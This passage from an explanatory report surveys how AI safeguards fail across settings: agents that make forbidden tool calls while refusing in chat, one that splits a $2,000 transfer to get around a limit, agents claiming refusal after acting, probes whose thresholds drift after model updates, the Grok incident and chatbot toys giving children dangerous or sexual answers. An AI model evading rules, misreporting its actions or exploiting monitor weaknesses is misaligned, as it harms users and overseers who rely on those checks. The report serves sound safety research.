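Across all eight models, refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points between the first column and the last. Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference. Showing it the tools lowered refusals in every model, even though the instructions still asked for an answer in prose. The system prompt in that condition also told the model to emit tool calls, which may have caused some of the drop, but refusals still fell in all eight models after the researchers removed that instruction. In chat, the four models in the table look almost equally safe, with refusal rates of 94% to 100%, so a chat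 test would not have revealed the differences that appeared with tools.

A direction that Rodríguez and colleagues derived from chat requests still separated harmful from harmless tool requests, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91, so the models were still detecting harm. But at the same level of apparent harm, they refused less often when they had tools. In terms of the filters described earlier, the scores were still informative, but the threshold for refusal had risen. The study does not establish which stage of training causes this.

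*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) provides some evidence that training models to refuse harmful requests in plain text can also reduce unsafe tool calls. The training included no examples of tool calls. In three cases, the models then made fewer unsafe calls and still used tools for harmless tasks, although some unsafe calls remained.

The same study shows why a test should check an agent's answers as well as its tool calls. The agents could fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. Mistral-7B did so for just 7.8% of the requests, but it often gave a harmful answer from memory instead. Counting those answers raised its harm rate to 67.2%.

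### Breaking a rule without a harmful request

All the requests so far were harmful in themselves. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) instead gave models ordinary banking tasks that conflicted with a rule. Their simulated bank prohibited transfers over $1,000 and also prohibited splitting a larger sum into smaller transfers. When asked in chat to move $2,000, a model refused and cited the limit. Given the same prompt and a transfer tool, it sent $1,000 twice.

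Over 1,500 runs, the highest violation rate with tools was 85%, for Llama 3.1 70B on tasks that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. The paper's abstract reports perfect compliance without tools, but the detailed results show this only for Llama. Without tools, Mistral 7B gave advice that broke the rules in 18% of the tasks that needed arithmetic and 18% of those that described an emergency. Its violation rate in the emergency tasks was the same with tools. Comparing results with and without tools is uneven because a model without tools can give bad advice about a transfer but cannot make the transfer.

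Yu and colleagues tested only two models on one kind of task, so the 85% is weak evidence about agents in general. The experiment does show a gap that a harm filter would not close, because the violation comes from combining two calls that each look permitted. Neither a request to move money between accounts nor a transfer of $1,000 contains anything harmful for the filter to detect.

### One system prompt, very different results

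A developer who learns that an agent makes unsafe calls may add a warning to its system prompt. Gupta and colleagues tested a neutral system prompt, one with explicit safety rules and one that encouraged tool use. The table shows the conditioned divergence under each prompt.

| Model | Neutral | Safety-reinforcing | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
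| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |

Gemma and Mistral started at the same level, but the safety rules removed almost all of Gemma's divergence and almost none of Mistral's. A team that developed the prompt on Gemma could copy it to a Mistral agent and get almost no protection. The figures are uncertain because each is based on at most 128 requests, and for Mistral a change of two points is about one request. The chat versions also used the same three system prompts, so the columns don't cover exactly the same set of refused requests. Still, these limitations are hard to see as the explanation for such a large difference between the two models.

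Larger models also vary. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models in February 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The safety-reinforcing prompt told the model to verify that the action was authorised before any call, and to explain a refusal instead of going ahead. The tool-encouraging prompt told it to call tools proactively. This table shows the share of all harmful test runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call, whether or not it would have refused in chat.

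| Model | Neutral | Safety-reinforcing | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |

The safety prompt helped all six, by 15 to 42 points. Oddly, encouraging tool use led DeepSeek to make about half as many calls per run, so it broke fewer rules.

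Claude's low numbers have a similar explanation. Under the neutral prompt, it used no tools in 74% of runs, so those runs could not include a forbidden call. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. Claude's tendency not to act did protect the data in this test, but a company that adapted Claude to use tools more readily could lose much of that protection.

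Written refusals were again unreliable. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, but in 211 of them (79%) it had already attempted a forbidden call. In some of these runs, the model may have looked something up, realised that it was confidential and declined to pass it on, which would be less alarming. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that the lookup is itself the violation. That is right for a record nobody should open, but less clear when the model could not have known beforehand what the tool would return. In their tests, however, the tool descriptions stated that the data were sensitive.

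### Blocking the call from outside

Software outside the model can check each tool call and block forbidden ones, whatever the model writes. Cartagena and Teixeira found that this reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 points under the neutral prompt. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the test could have missed a change of less than about 10 points.

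A block on an agent's actions can hide a fault while it protects people, as the Therac-20's circuits did. Recording the blocked attempts would reveal the fault before another team copies the agent without the block.

One of Claude's reasoning records shows that an agent can itself rely on a protection that may be missing. In a test about managing computer systems, Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it but still tried to read four passwords and keys. It reasoned that the tools' own access controls would determine whether the user had permission. An outside check blocked the calls in that run, but the tools would have returned the secrets in the runs without one.

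### How far the findings reach

All these agents worked with simulated tools. Cartagena and Teixeira's tools returned every record they held to anyone who asked. A real hospital system would probably have rejected the patient ID that Gemma invented. The studies therefore measure what models attempt, and a well-protected system would reduce the harm. The remaining harm would not necessarily be small, because companies often give an agent real access so that it can do its job.

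Most of the models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Gupta and colleagues, Rodríguez and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. Nawal and colleagues also tested three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. These fetched the web page for 21–44% of harmful requests and 93–99% of harmless ones, so they distinguished between the two, but not reliably. The strongest models in any of these experiments were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their developers have since released newer ones.

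Developers now test newer models as agents, separately from chat. OpenAI reports that in agentic settings, GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or planning a violent attack. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code, its coding tool, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, though it also refused more harmless ones. But the two models performed about equally well in Anthropic's general tests of harmful requests, which is another sign that safety in chat and safety with tools can change independently.

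These results suggest that agents are improving, but they compare a new model with its predecessor. They don't measure how much protection a given model loses when it moves from chat to tool use, which a developer who reuses a chat safeguard needs to know.

Part of a model's safety can come from the product around it. In Anthropic's tests, the safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat service, claude.ai, made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the programming interface without a system prompt. Anthropic saw the same benefit with Claude Mythos 5.1. A developer who tries a Claude model on claude.ai and then builds an agent through the programming interface gets the same model without those instructions, unless they write replacements.

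## Model and code updates beneath an unchanged safeguard

A safeguard's setting can change without its owner's knowledge when someone else replaces the model or code it depends on. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its free moderation service and warns that policies built on the service's scores "may need recalibration over time". A forum that hides posts scoring above 0.4 could therefore start hiding different posts, even if it keeps the same code and the same model name, "omni-moderation-latest".

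Probes depend on their model more closely than other safeguards do, so they are especially exposed to model updates. Each new version of a model is in effect a new setting for a probe, even if the users and their requests stay the same. Companies already use probes in products. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads the activations of Claude Opus 5 on every request.

### Why a fixed threshold stops working

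Suppose a filter's scores for harmless and harmful messages each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless messages and 3 for harmful ones. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, and later an update moves every score by the same amount.

| | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
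| Every score falls by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Every score rises by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.983 |

As explained earlier, such a shift does not change the AUROC. For these distributions it is

AUROC = Φ(3 / √2) ≈ 0.983

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and 3 is the distance between the two means. Moving both means together leaves that distance unchanged. A developer who checked the updated system by its AUROC would find nothing wrong.

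Lower scores can even look like an improvement. Among 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, the original filter flags 75 harmful messages and about 98 harmless ones, so 43% of its flags are correct. After every score falls by 1, it flags 37 harmful messages and about 4 harmless ones, so 90% of its flags are correct. Reviewers have far less work and see few false alarms, but 63 harmful messages get through instead of 25.

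An update can also spread the scores out. If the standard deviation of the harmless scores rose from 1 to 1.3 and their mean stayed at 0, the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to about 3.7%.

### Frozen probes on 16 updated models

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured such shifts on real models. They took 16 pairs of publicly available language models, each an older model and its successor. For each pair, they trained a probe on the older model to recognise harmful prompts and set a threshold that 1% of harmless prompts reached. They then ran the same probe and threshold on the successor. They repeated two of the pairs on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total.

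Shire and Kim say that the probe fails closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and fails open if the rate falls to half or less. By that definition, it failed closed in ten tests, failed open in one, and did neither in the other seven. The table shows eight of the 18 tests.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
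| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat model | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat models | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, chat models | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat models | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
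| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat models | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first row shows the largest rise in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, though this was its largest change in any of the 18 tests. (The factors in the table are averages of ratios over many random splits of the data, so 17.4 is not exactly 15.12 / 1.01.) The probe also caught twice as many harmful prompts as before, but a flag was much weaker evidence of harm. By the odds rule, a flag multiplied the odds of harm by about 39 before the update and by about 5 after it.

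The last row shows the more dangerous failure. Recall fell by half and false alarms nearly disappeared, much as in the invented example where every score falls by 1. The new version of Mistral also changed how the model encodes word positions and removed a limit on how far back it looks in a text, so the change in weights may not be the only cause.

### How often updates do damage

Shire and Kim tested the probe on two groups of updates. In the first, it failed closed in eight of nine tests. Six of the seven updates in that group replaced a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with its chat version, and both models read the prompts as plain text. In the second group, the probe failed in only three of nine tests. Nearly all the older models in that group were already chat models, and the chat models received each prompt in their usual chat format. The kind of update, the prompt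 format and the data all changed between the groups, so the difference in failures can't be attributed to any one of them.

Some outside evidence suggests that the kind of update matters. Shire and Kim cite *The Base Case*, an anonymous paper from October 2026, which also found that thresholds drift while rankings stay stable. In its tests, updates to models that already had chat training moved the threshold less than updates to base models did.

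The second group better reflects what operators would meet in practice, because few products replace a base model with a chat model underneath a working probe. For this group, but not the first, Shire and Kim also fixed the rule for choosing updates before they had any results. Six of the nine updates did no damage by Shire and Kim's definition, but four of those six were later steps in the training of two models, OLMo-2 and Tulu-3, which users would not normally meet as separate releases. Of the four updates from one released chat model to the next, one failed open, one narrowly failed closed and two stayed within the limits.

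Across both groups, seven of the 16 updates did no damage, but that count depends on the details of the test. With a threshold set for 5% false positives instead of 1%, the probe stayed within the limits in 12 of the 18 tests instead of seven. When the probe read only the last position of the prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, the Llama chat update failed open instead of closed, and the Qwen chat update, harmless before, also failed open. The researchers could also choose a different layer of the model in this variant, so the reading position may not be the only reason for these changes.

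An average over all harmless prompts can also hide a larger increase in false positives on some of them. The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised the probe's overall false-positive rate by a factor of only 1.2, but it raised the rate on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous requests, by a factor of 2.2. Users who often send such prompts would notice the increase.

All the models were small, with at most nine billion parameters, and only one update made the probe fail open. Shire and Kim say that this one case doesn't support any general conclusion. The case shows that a routine version change can halve a probe's recall, but it is almost no evidence of how often this happens.

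Updates meant to improve safety may disturb a probe more than other updates do. Shire and Kim fine-tuned (further trained) the Mistral base model separately on general instructions and on safety data. On a logarithmic scale, the safety data moved the probe's false-positive rate about 5.5 times as far from its target as the general instructions did. This may have happened because the safety training moved the activations of harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They ran each kind of training only once, so another run might give a different ratio.

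### Finding the shift without labels

After an update, a developer rarely has freshly labelled examples. But the developer may still have the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold, and can run them through the new model. If T is the threshold, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the new scores, the estimated false-positive rate is

1 − Φ((T − m) / s)

In the example above, raising every score by 1 gives 1 − Φ(2.33 − 1), or about 9%. Shire and Kim's check raises an alarm if the estimate at least doubles or falls by half or more.

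They tried this check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer from the first group. It flagged 91.8% of the damaged cases and cleared 89.8% of the undamaged ones. A check based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the damaged cases. Counting how many stored prompts reached the old threshold worked about as well as the formula, flagging 93.6% of the damaged cases and clearing 88.6% of the undamaged ones, so a developer hardly needs the normal distribution for this purpose.

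The formula is more useful for explaining what went wrong. In the second group, where Shire and Kim had recorded their prediction in advance, the changes in mean and spread together accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. The change in the mean alone did so in 46. But the rate had barely changed in most of the 63 cases, which made it easy to predict. In the 22 cases where it had changed more, the mean and spread together accounted for the change in 17.

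To make the repair, the developer uses the same stored prompts to choose a new threshold that 1% of them reach on the new model, and leaves the probe unchanged. In all nine tests of the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Recall didn't always return to its old level. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, it was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

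The stored prompts must resemble the traffic for which the developer set the threshold, and nobody else should be able to change them. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, so planting ten harmful prompts with very high scores can push it above the score of every harmless prompt. When Shire and Kim did this, the probe flagged no more than 1.7% of harmful prompts.

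Neither the check nor the repair uses harmful prompts. This is a serious gap, because an update could lower the scores of harmful messages without changing those of harmless ones. Shire and Kim deliberately caused this by training a model so that the probe missed more prompts in one category of harm. For one of the three categories they targeted, the label-free check and the AUROC check both failed to flag the loss in three of five attempts. A small stored set of labelled harmful prompts, 47 to 99 per category, revealed it every time.

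### When the ranking suffers too

A new threshold helps only if the probe still scores harmful prompts above harmless ones. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) used AUROC to test whether probes still separate the two classes after a model is updated. He trained probes for four tasks, such as recognising harmful requests or personal information, on a Gemma model with two billion parameters and a Qwen model with seven billion. He then applied up to twelve kinds of update to each model and measured the same probes' AUROC again. He counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop and considered a probe unusable if its AUROC was below 0.70.

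Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, caused a big drop in probe performance in only 1.9% of 840 tests and left no probe unusable. Fine-tuning caused a big drop in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and made 13.75% of the probes unusable. Duan attributes the difference to quantisation being designed to preserve what a model does, whereas fine-tuning can rearrange its activations. The evidence is more limited than the total of 2,520 tests suggests, because there were only two models and each layer and each repeat of the probe's training counts as a separate test.

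The task also made a large difference. Probes for personal information had a big drop in 57.1% of tests, compared with 7.9% for probes that separate dangerous requests from safe ones that resemble them. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions taught the model to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations those probes read.

Even a small model update can weaken an unchanged safeguard. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* fine-tuned Qwen models on 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught the model to refuse. According to Shire and Kim's summary, the AUROC of standard probes fell by an average of 5.1 to 9.7 points. The paper's own probes, which use each activation's position relative to fixed reference points, lost less.

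In Duan's tests, the updated models had usually kept the information that the probes needed. Probes retrained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and learns to convert the new activations back into the old form. This method repaired all 111 damaged cases in the set where he tried it, counting a case as repaired if the probe recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70.

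Duan measures damage to the ranking, whereas Shire and Kim measure damage at the threshold, which is why their findings seem to disagree. By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 tests shows a stale probe, even the one where false positives rose fifteenfold. Duan does not report the false-positive rate at an unchanged threshold, so his reassuring result for quantisation covers only the ranking. A repair for one kind of damage may not fix the other. When Shire and Kim converted new activations back into the old form, one method left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine tests of the first group, and another did so in six.

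### Confident mistakes

A classifier can remain confident after it stops working, so operators cannot safely rely on a drop in confidence to warn them. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. The AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than guessing, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its mistakes.

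The reason lies in how such a classifier turns a score s into a probability that a text is toxic:

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 3 gives a 95% probability that the text is harmful. If noise changes the score to −3, that probability falls to 5%, so the classifier is now just as confident that the text is harmless.

The reported size of the drift is much less convincing. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise that breaks the classifier as about 2% of an embedding's length, or a turn of about one degree. By their own formula, however, they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers. For an embedding of length 1, that noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which is a turn of roughly 30 degrees. They also report a collapse when they move every embedding by the same small step. This result is hard to understand, since such a step should move all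 the scores by nearly the same amount and leave the AUROC almost unchanged.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may produce a different kind of drift. Their experiment is good evidence that average confidence is a poor way to detect failures, but it can't show that ordinary updates reduce classifiers to guessing. The real updates Duan studied made some probes unusable and left many others nearly as good as before. Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that chat training makes such classifiers more fragile, but they compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with a four-billion-parameter chat model, so the difference could be due to size.

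### System prompts carried to another model

The effect of a system prompt also depends on the model. In the five-agent comparison described earlier, the same safety rules removed almost all of one model's unsafe tool calls and almost none of those made by another developer's model. Developers more often reuse a prompt from one version of a model to the next, where they may expect its effect to change less.

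Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* calls the move from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 "mostly drop-in" but gives an example of an instruction that stops working. Fable 5.1 usually follows a line such as "answer directly without deliberating", but in Anthropic's tests, such a line did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking when the effort setting, which controls how hard the model works, was medium or higher. Anthropic gives no figures for how often either model follows the instruction, which concerns speed, not safety. The example shows that a newer and more capable model may follow a particular line less reliably, but it does not show how often this happens with safety rules.

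The change could still break a safeguard. Anthropic warns that a request with a low limit on response length may now end before the model has written any text, because thinking counts towards that limit. Suppose a developer uses Fable 5.1 as a guard model, tells it to answer "safe" or "unsafe" without deliberating, and allows only a few tokens. After the update, the model might return no verdict on some messages. If the developer's program blocks a message only when it receives the word "unsafe", it will let those messages through.

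*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes this kind of failure, called token-budget starvation, in guard models that reason before they answer. The hidden reasoning uses up the token limit before the model gives a valid safety score.

Some of the changes in Anthropic's guide cause obvious errors. For example, most platforms reject requests that use an outdated tool for operating a computer. Other changes cause no error, such as the difference in default effort between Opus 5.5, which defaults to medium, and Fable 5.2, which defaults to high. A request that omits the setting still succeeds after a switch between them, and according to the guide the difference "shows up only as different cost, latency, and results".

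Instructions written for older models can also affect newer ones too strongly. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that instructions to verify work, written for earlier models, make Claude Opus 5 check its work excessively, so developers should leave them out. Anthropic also adapts its own prompts to different models. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports that a newsletter writer captured Claude Code's system prompt and found that Anthropic had cut it by about 70% for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but kept the full 2,094 words for Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Shortening a prompt can be risky, because a rule that looks like a leftover from a weaker model may be there because of a past incident.

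When developers migrate to a new model, Anthropic advises them to review the instructions they carry over and rerun their own evaluations at different effort levels. Its *Prompting best practices* links to separate guides for individual models. The advice is sensible, but a developer whose evaluations measure only answer quality could follow it and never test a safety rule.

### Grok's old instructions

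In July 2025, a code update changed the behaviour of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, although the language model stayed the same. Users of the social network X can bring Grok into a discussion by typing "@grok" in a post. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The Dutch web page *groks instructies* reproduces xAI's public explanation of the incident.

According to xAI, the cause was an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot, meaning code that runs before the model receives its prompt. The update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, unexpectedly added a set of outdated instructions. xAI's staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. xAI says no other service using its models was affected. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*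 quotes the same account of the cause.

xAI tested the effect of different parts of Grok's instructions and identified three harmful lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok set aside its core values to engage users and repeat whatever leanings a discussion already had, including hate speech.

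An instruction to match a user's tone would be harmless in many settings. On X, anyone could set that tone, and the line about offending people made the model less likely to resist it. As with the alignment software on Ariane 5, a leftover part that the new system did not need could still run.

xAI says that it tests each new language model on its own and then again as part of Grok, together with the system prompt and tools. It does not say whether the code update went through the same tests. If only a new model triggers the full set of tests, a change to the prompt that reaches an old model can escape them.

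The explanation comes from xAI alone. Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, shortly before the incident, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI did not discuss in its statement how much this contributed.

The software developer Willison (2025) quoted xAI's list of the three lines on his blog and later found that the line about political correctness had never appeared in the system prompts xAI published. This fits xAI's account, since the update would have added the text outside the usual prompt. It also means that someone who read the published prompt on 8 July could not have known what instructions Grok was following.

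Grok's failure was noticed within hours because its replies were public and plainly abusive. The same fault in a private assistant could have lasted much longer. xAI deleted the old instructions, reran the discussions that had triggered the abusive replies, and added monitoring and further checks before release. It also promised to publish the new system prompt. Willison recommended publishing prompts automatically whenever xAI deploys new ones, because the manual process had clearly not kept up.

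## Products that pass adult safeguards on to children and patients

Grok's replies on X are public, but when a talking toy gives a bad answer, often only one child hears it, and the child may not know anything is wrong. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group that surveys the toy market every year, began testing toys with AI chatbots in 2025. Many of these toys run on models whose developers do not let young children use the developers' own apps.

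### How a model for adults ends up in a teddy bear

Developers of general models usually limit who may use their own apps. OpenAI, for example, does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT. It also sells other companies access to its models, under separate terms, so that they can build their own products. A toy maker that buys access writes a system prompt, perhaps adds a filter, and puts a microphone and a speaker inside a stuffed bear.

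A model used in a toy keeps its refusal training, but the age limit has little practical effect because the toy maker holds the account and the child never signs up. The toy also lacks any instructions the model's developer included in its own app, as happens when a company moves from claude.ai to Anthropic's programming interface.

The safeguards that do reach the toy follow a policy for adults. If a guest helping with dinner asks, "Where can I find knives in the house?", a model that answers is working as intended. The same words from a three-year-old call for a different response, so P(y | x), in the notation used earlier, has changed.

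Adult users also partly protect themselves, since they can ignore a foolish answer or recognise a dangerous one. In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), Rachel Franz of the child advocacy group Fairplay calls it "ridiculous" to expect young children to avoid harm from these toys. When a toy bear gives an answer and then advises the child to ask a grown-up, the advice helps only if the child follows it.

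For PIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI for its position on companies that put its models into children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require such companies to "keep minors safe", and said it offers tools to detect harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG could not determine whether toy makers had to use those tools or whether they did use them.

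### Three toys, short talks and long ones

For that first report, PIRG bought four toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth, a small plastic robot, could not hold an internet connection. The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations lasting from 10 minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to 5 on the two toys that had an age setting. The toys did not always answer the same question the same way, so Murray and colleagues present the results as a sample of what the toys can produce.

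| Toy | Gave the location of | Adult topics in short talks | Adult topics in longer talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok (a stuffed rocket, unrelated to xAI's chatbot) | Plastic bags | Changed the subject | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3 (a robot with a screen) | Plastic bags, matches | Usually referred the user to an adult | Carried almost nothing over from one prompt to the next |
| FoloToy's Kumma (a teddy bear) | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Discussed sexual topics in detail |

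Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In one conversation, the researchers started with a children's cartoon and innocent ideas for a date, then introduced the word "kink". Kumma listed several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations, it brought up explicit themes that nobody had mentioned. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. But the bear started on the subject after a single word from the user, and a child could pick up such a word anywhere.

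Kumma's owners could also use a web page to choose a different AI model. With Mistral Large, the bear gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, along with a warning that matches are for grown-ups. A parent who tried another model for livelier stories could have changed how safe the toy was without knowing it.

Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher asked it to dance, it described a taunting move from the game. Such mishearing would not happen in a chat window, and a filter that checks only the transcript cannot detect that the child said something else.

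### Why longer conversations are riskier

A parent who asked Kumma a few questions before giving it as a gift might have noticed only some clumsy changes of subject, because the worst answers came later in the conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged this weakness in August 2025, writing that in a long exchange "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Murray and colleagues see the same pattern in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after consulting ChatGPT, and whose family sued OpenAI. Safeguards can therefore weaken in the developer's own app too, but a toy sold as a companion encourages long conversations from the start.

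PIRG's tests do not identify the cause. A language model reads the conversation so far before it writes each reply, so the system prompt is followed by more and more text that may work against it. Each new question may also be only slightly worse than the last one the model answered. Murray and colleagues note that safeguards fail especially often when the user approaches a forbidden topic gradually. Miko 3 kept so little of the conversation that it handled each question as if it were the first, which made it a dull companion but largely immune to this problem. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, Miko could not recall it.

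In the longer tests, the researchers also asked about sex more persistently, so some of Kumma's decline may be due to pressure rather than the number of turns. Curio's Grok kept to its limits for just as long, which suggests that a product maker can do something about the problem. Kumma's decline is a failure of longer operation, like the Patriot's, and a test made up of single questions will miss it.

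### Suspension and return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published its findings, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its Kumma bear and, as Combs (2025) reports, changed it after an internal safety audit. The bear was back on sale by December 2025, when PIRG retested it and found that it no longer gave instructions on matches or kinks.

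The repair seems to have lasted. In PIRG's tests a year later, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Kumma had done worst in 2025 and was now one of the better products, so a toy maker can add substantial protection to a general model. But FoloToy made its changes only after outsiders had published the failures. The suspension also came only after the report, though OpenAI's monitoring may have picked up earlier signs of trouble.

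### What a developer has to tell the provider

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because FoloToy had become notorious. In March 2026, PIRG published another report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, on what AI providers find out about customers before giving them access. PIRG's researchers applied for developer access as any small company might. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to do with its models and whether the product was for minors.

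The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the platforms as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Anthropic's sign-up question therefore did not keep the simulated bear off its platform. Such a question can still help by giving the provider a reason to apply stricter checks to an account, but only if the applicant answers honestly and the provider acts on the answer.

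PIRG also found more than two dozen toys advertised online as running on leading AI models. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* treats the claim as fact, but a seller may name a famous model when the toy runs on something else. In 2025, PIRG could not determine exactly which models Curio and Miko were using, even though it had the toys. Parents have no better way to check, and they may never learn that a toy maker has changed models.

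The test covered only sign-up, which is the first barrier. A provider could still detect a children's product later from its traffic, since a system prompt that begins by describing a cuddly bear for preschoolers is not hard to recognise. PIRG's simulated bear never went on sale, so the test does not show how long a real one would have gone undetected.

### Seven toys in November 2026

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its next annual report, and two did badly, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The GoLabs AI Panda, which costs $120, listed ten places to find knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, described where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags. Both toys also gave sexually explicit answers, and their safeguards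 became less reliable as the conversations continued.

PIRG had already obtained explicit answers from Alilo's bunny in late 2025. Alilo told NBC News at the time that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later, PIRG judged that any changes Alilo had made were not enough. The safeguards worked at first but "eventually" failed. This could happen if Alilo had tested its changes only with short questions, but PIRG's findings do not establish whether it did.

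Another of the toys, a robotic pet called the Ropet Kamomo, has a Minor Mode that is supposed to stop it from taking new photographs, but it took pictures of a researcher while the mode was on. A parent who had switched the mode on could hardly have noticed the failure, and had every reason to think the camera was off.

NBC News ran its own tests that month. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, describes a plush cat from the company Contixo, advertised for "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" from age three. Asked about the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar, it listed mass killings, rape and the burning of villages. That would be an accurate short answer for an adult, and a filter set for adults should allow it, so the underlying model may not have malfunctioned.

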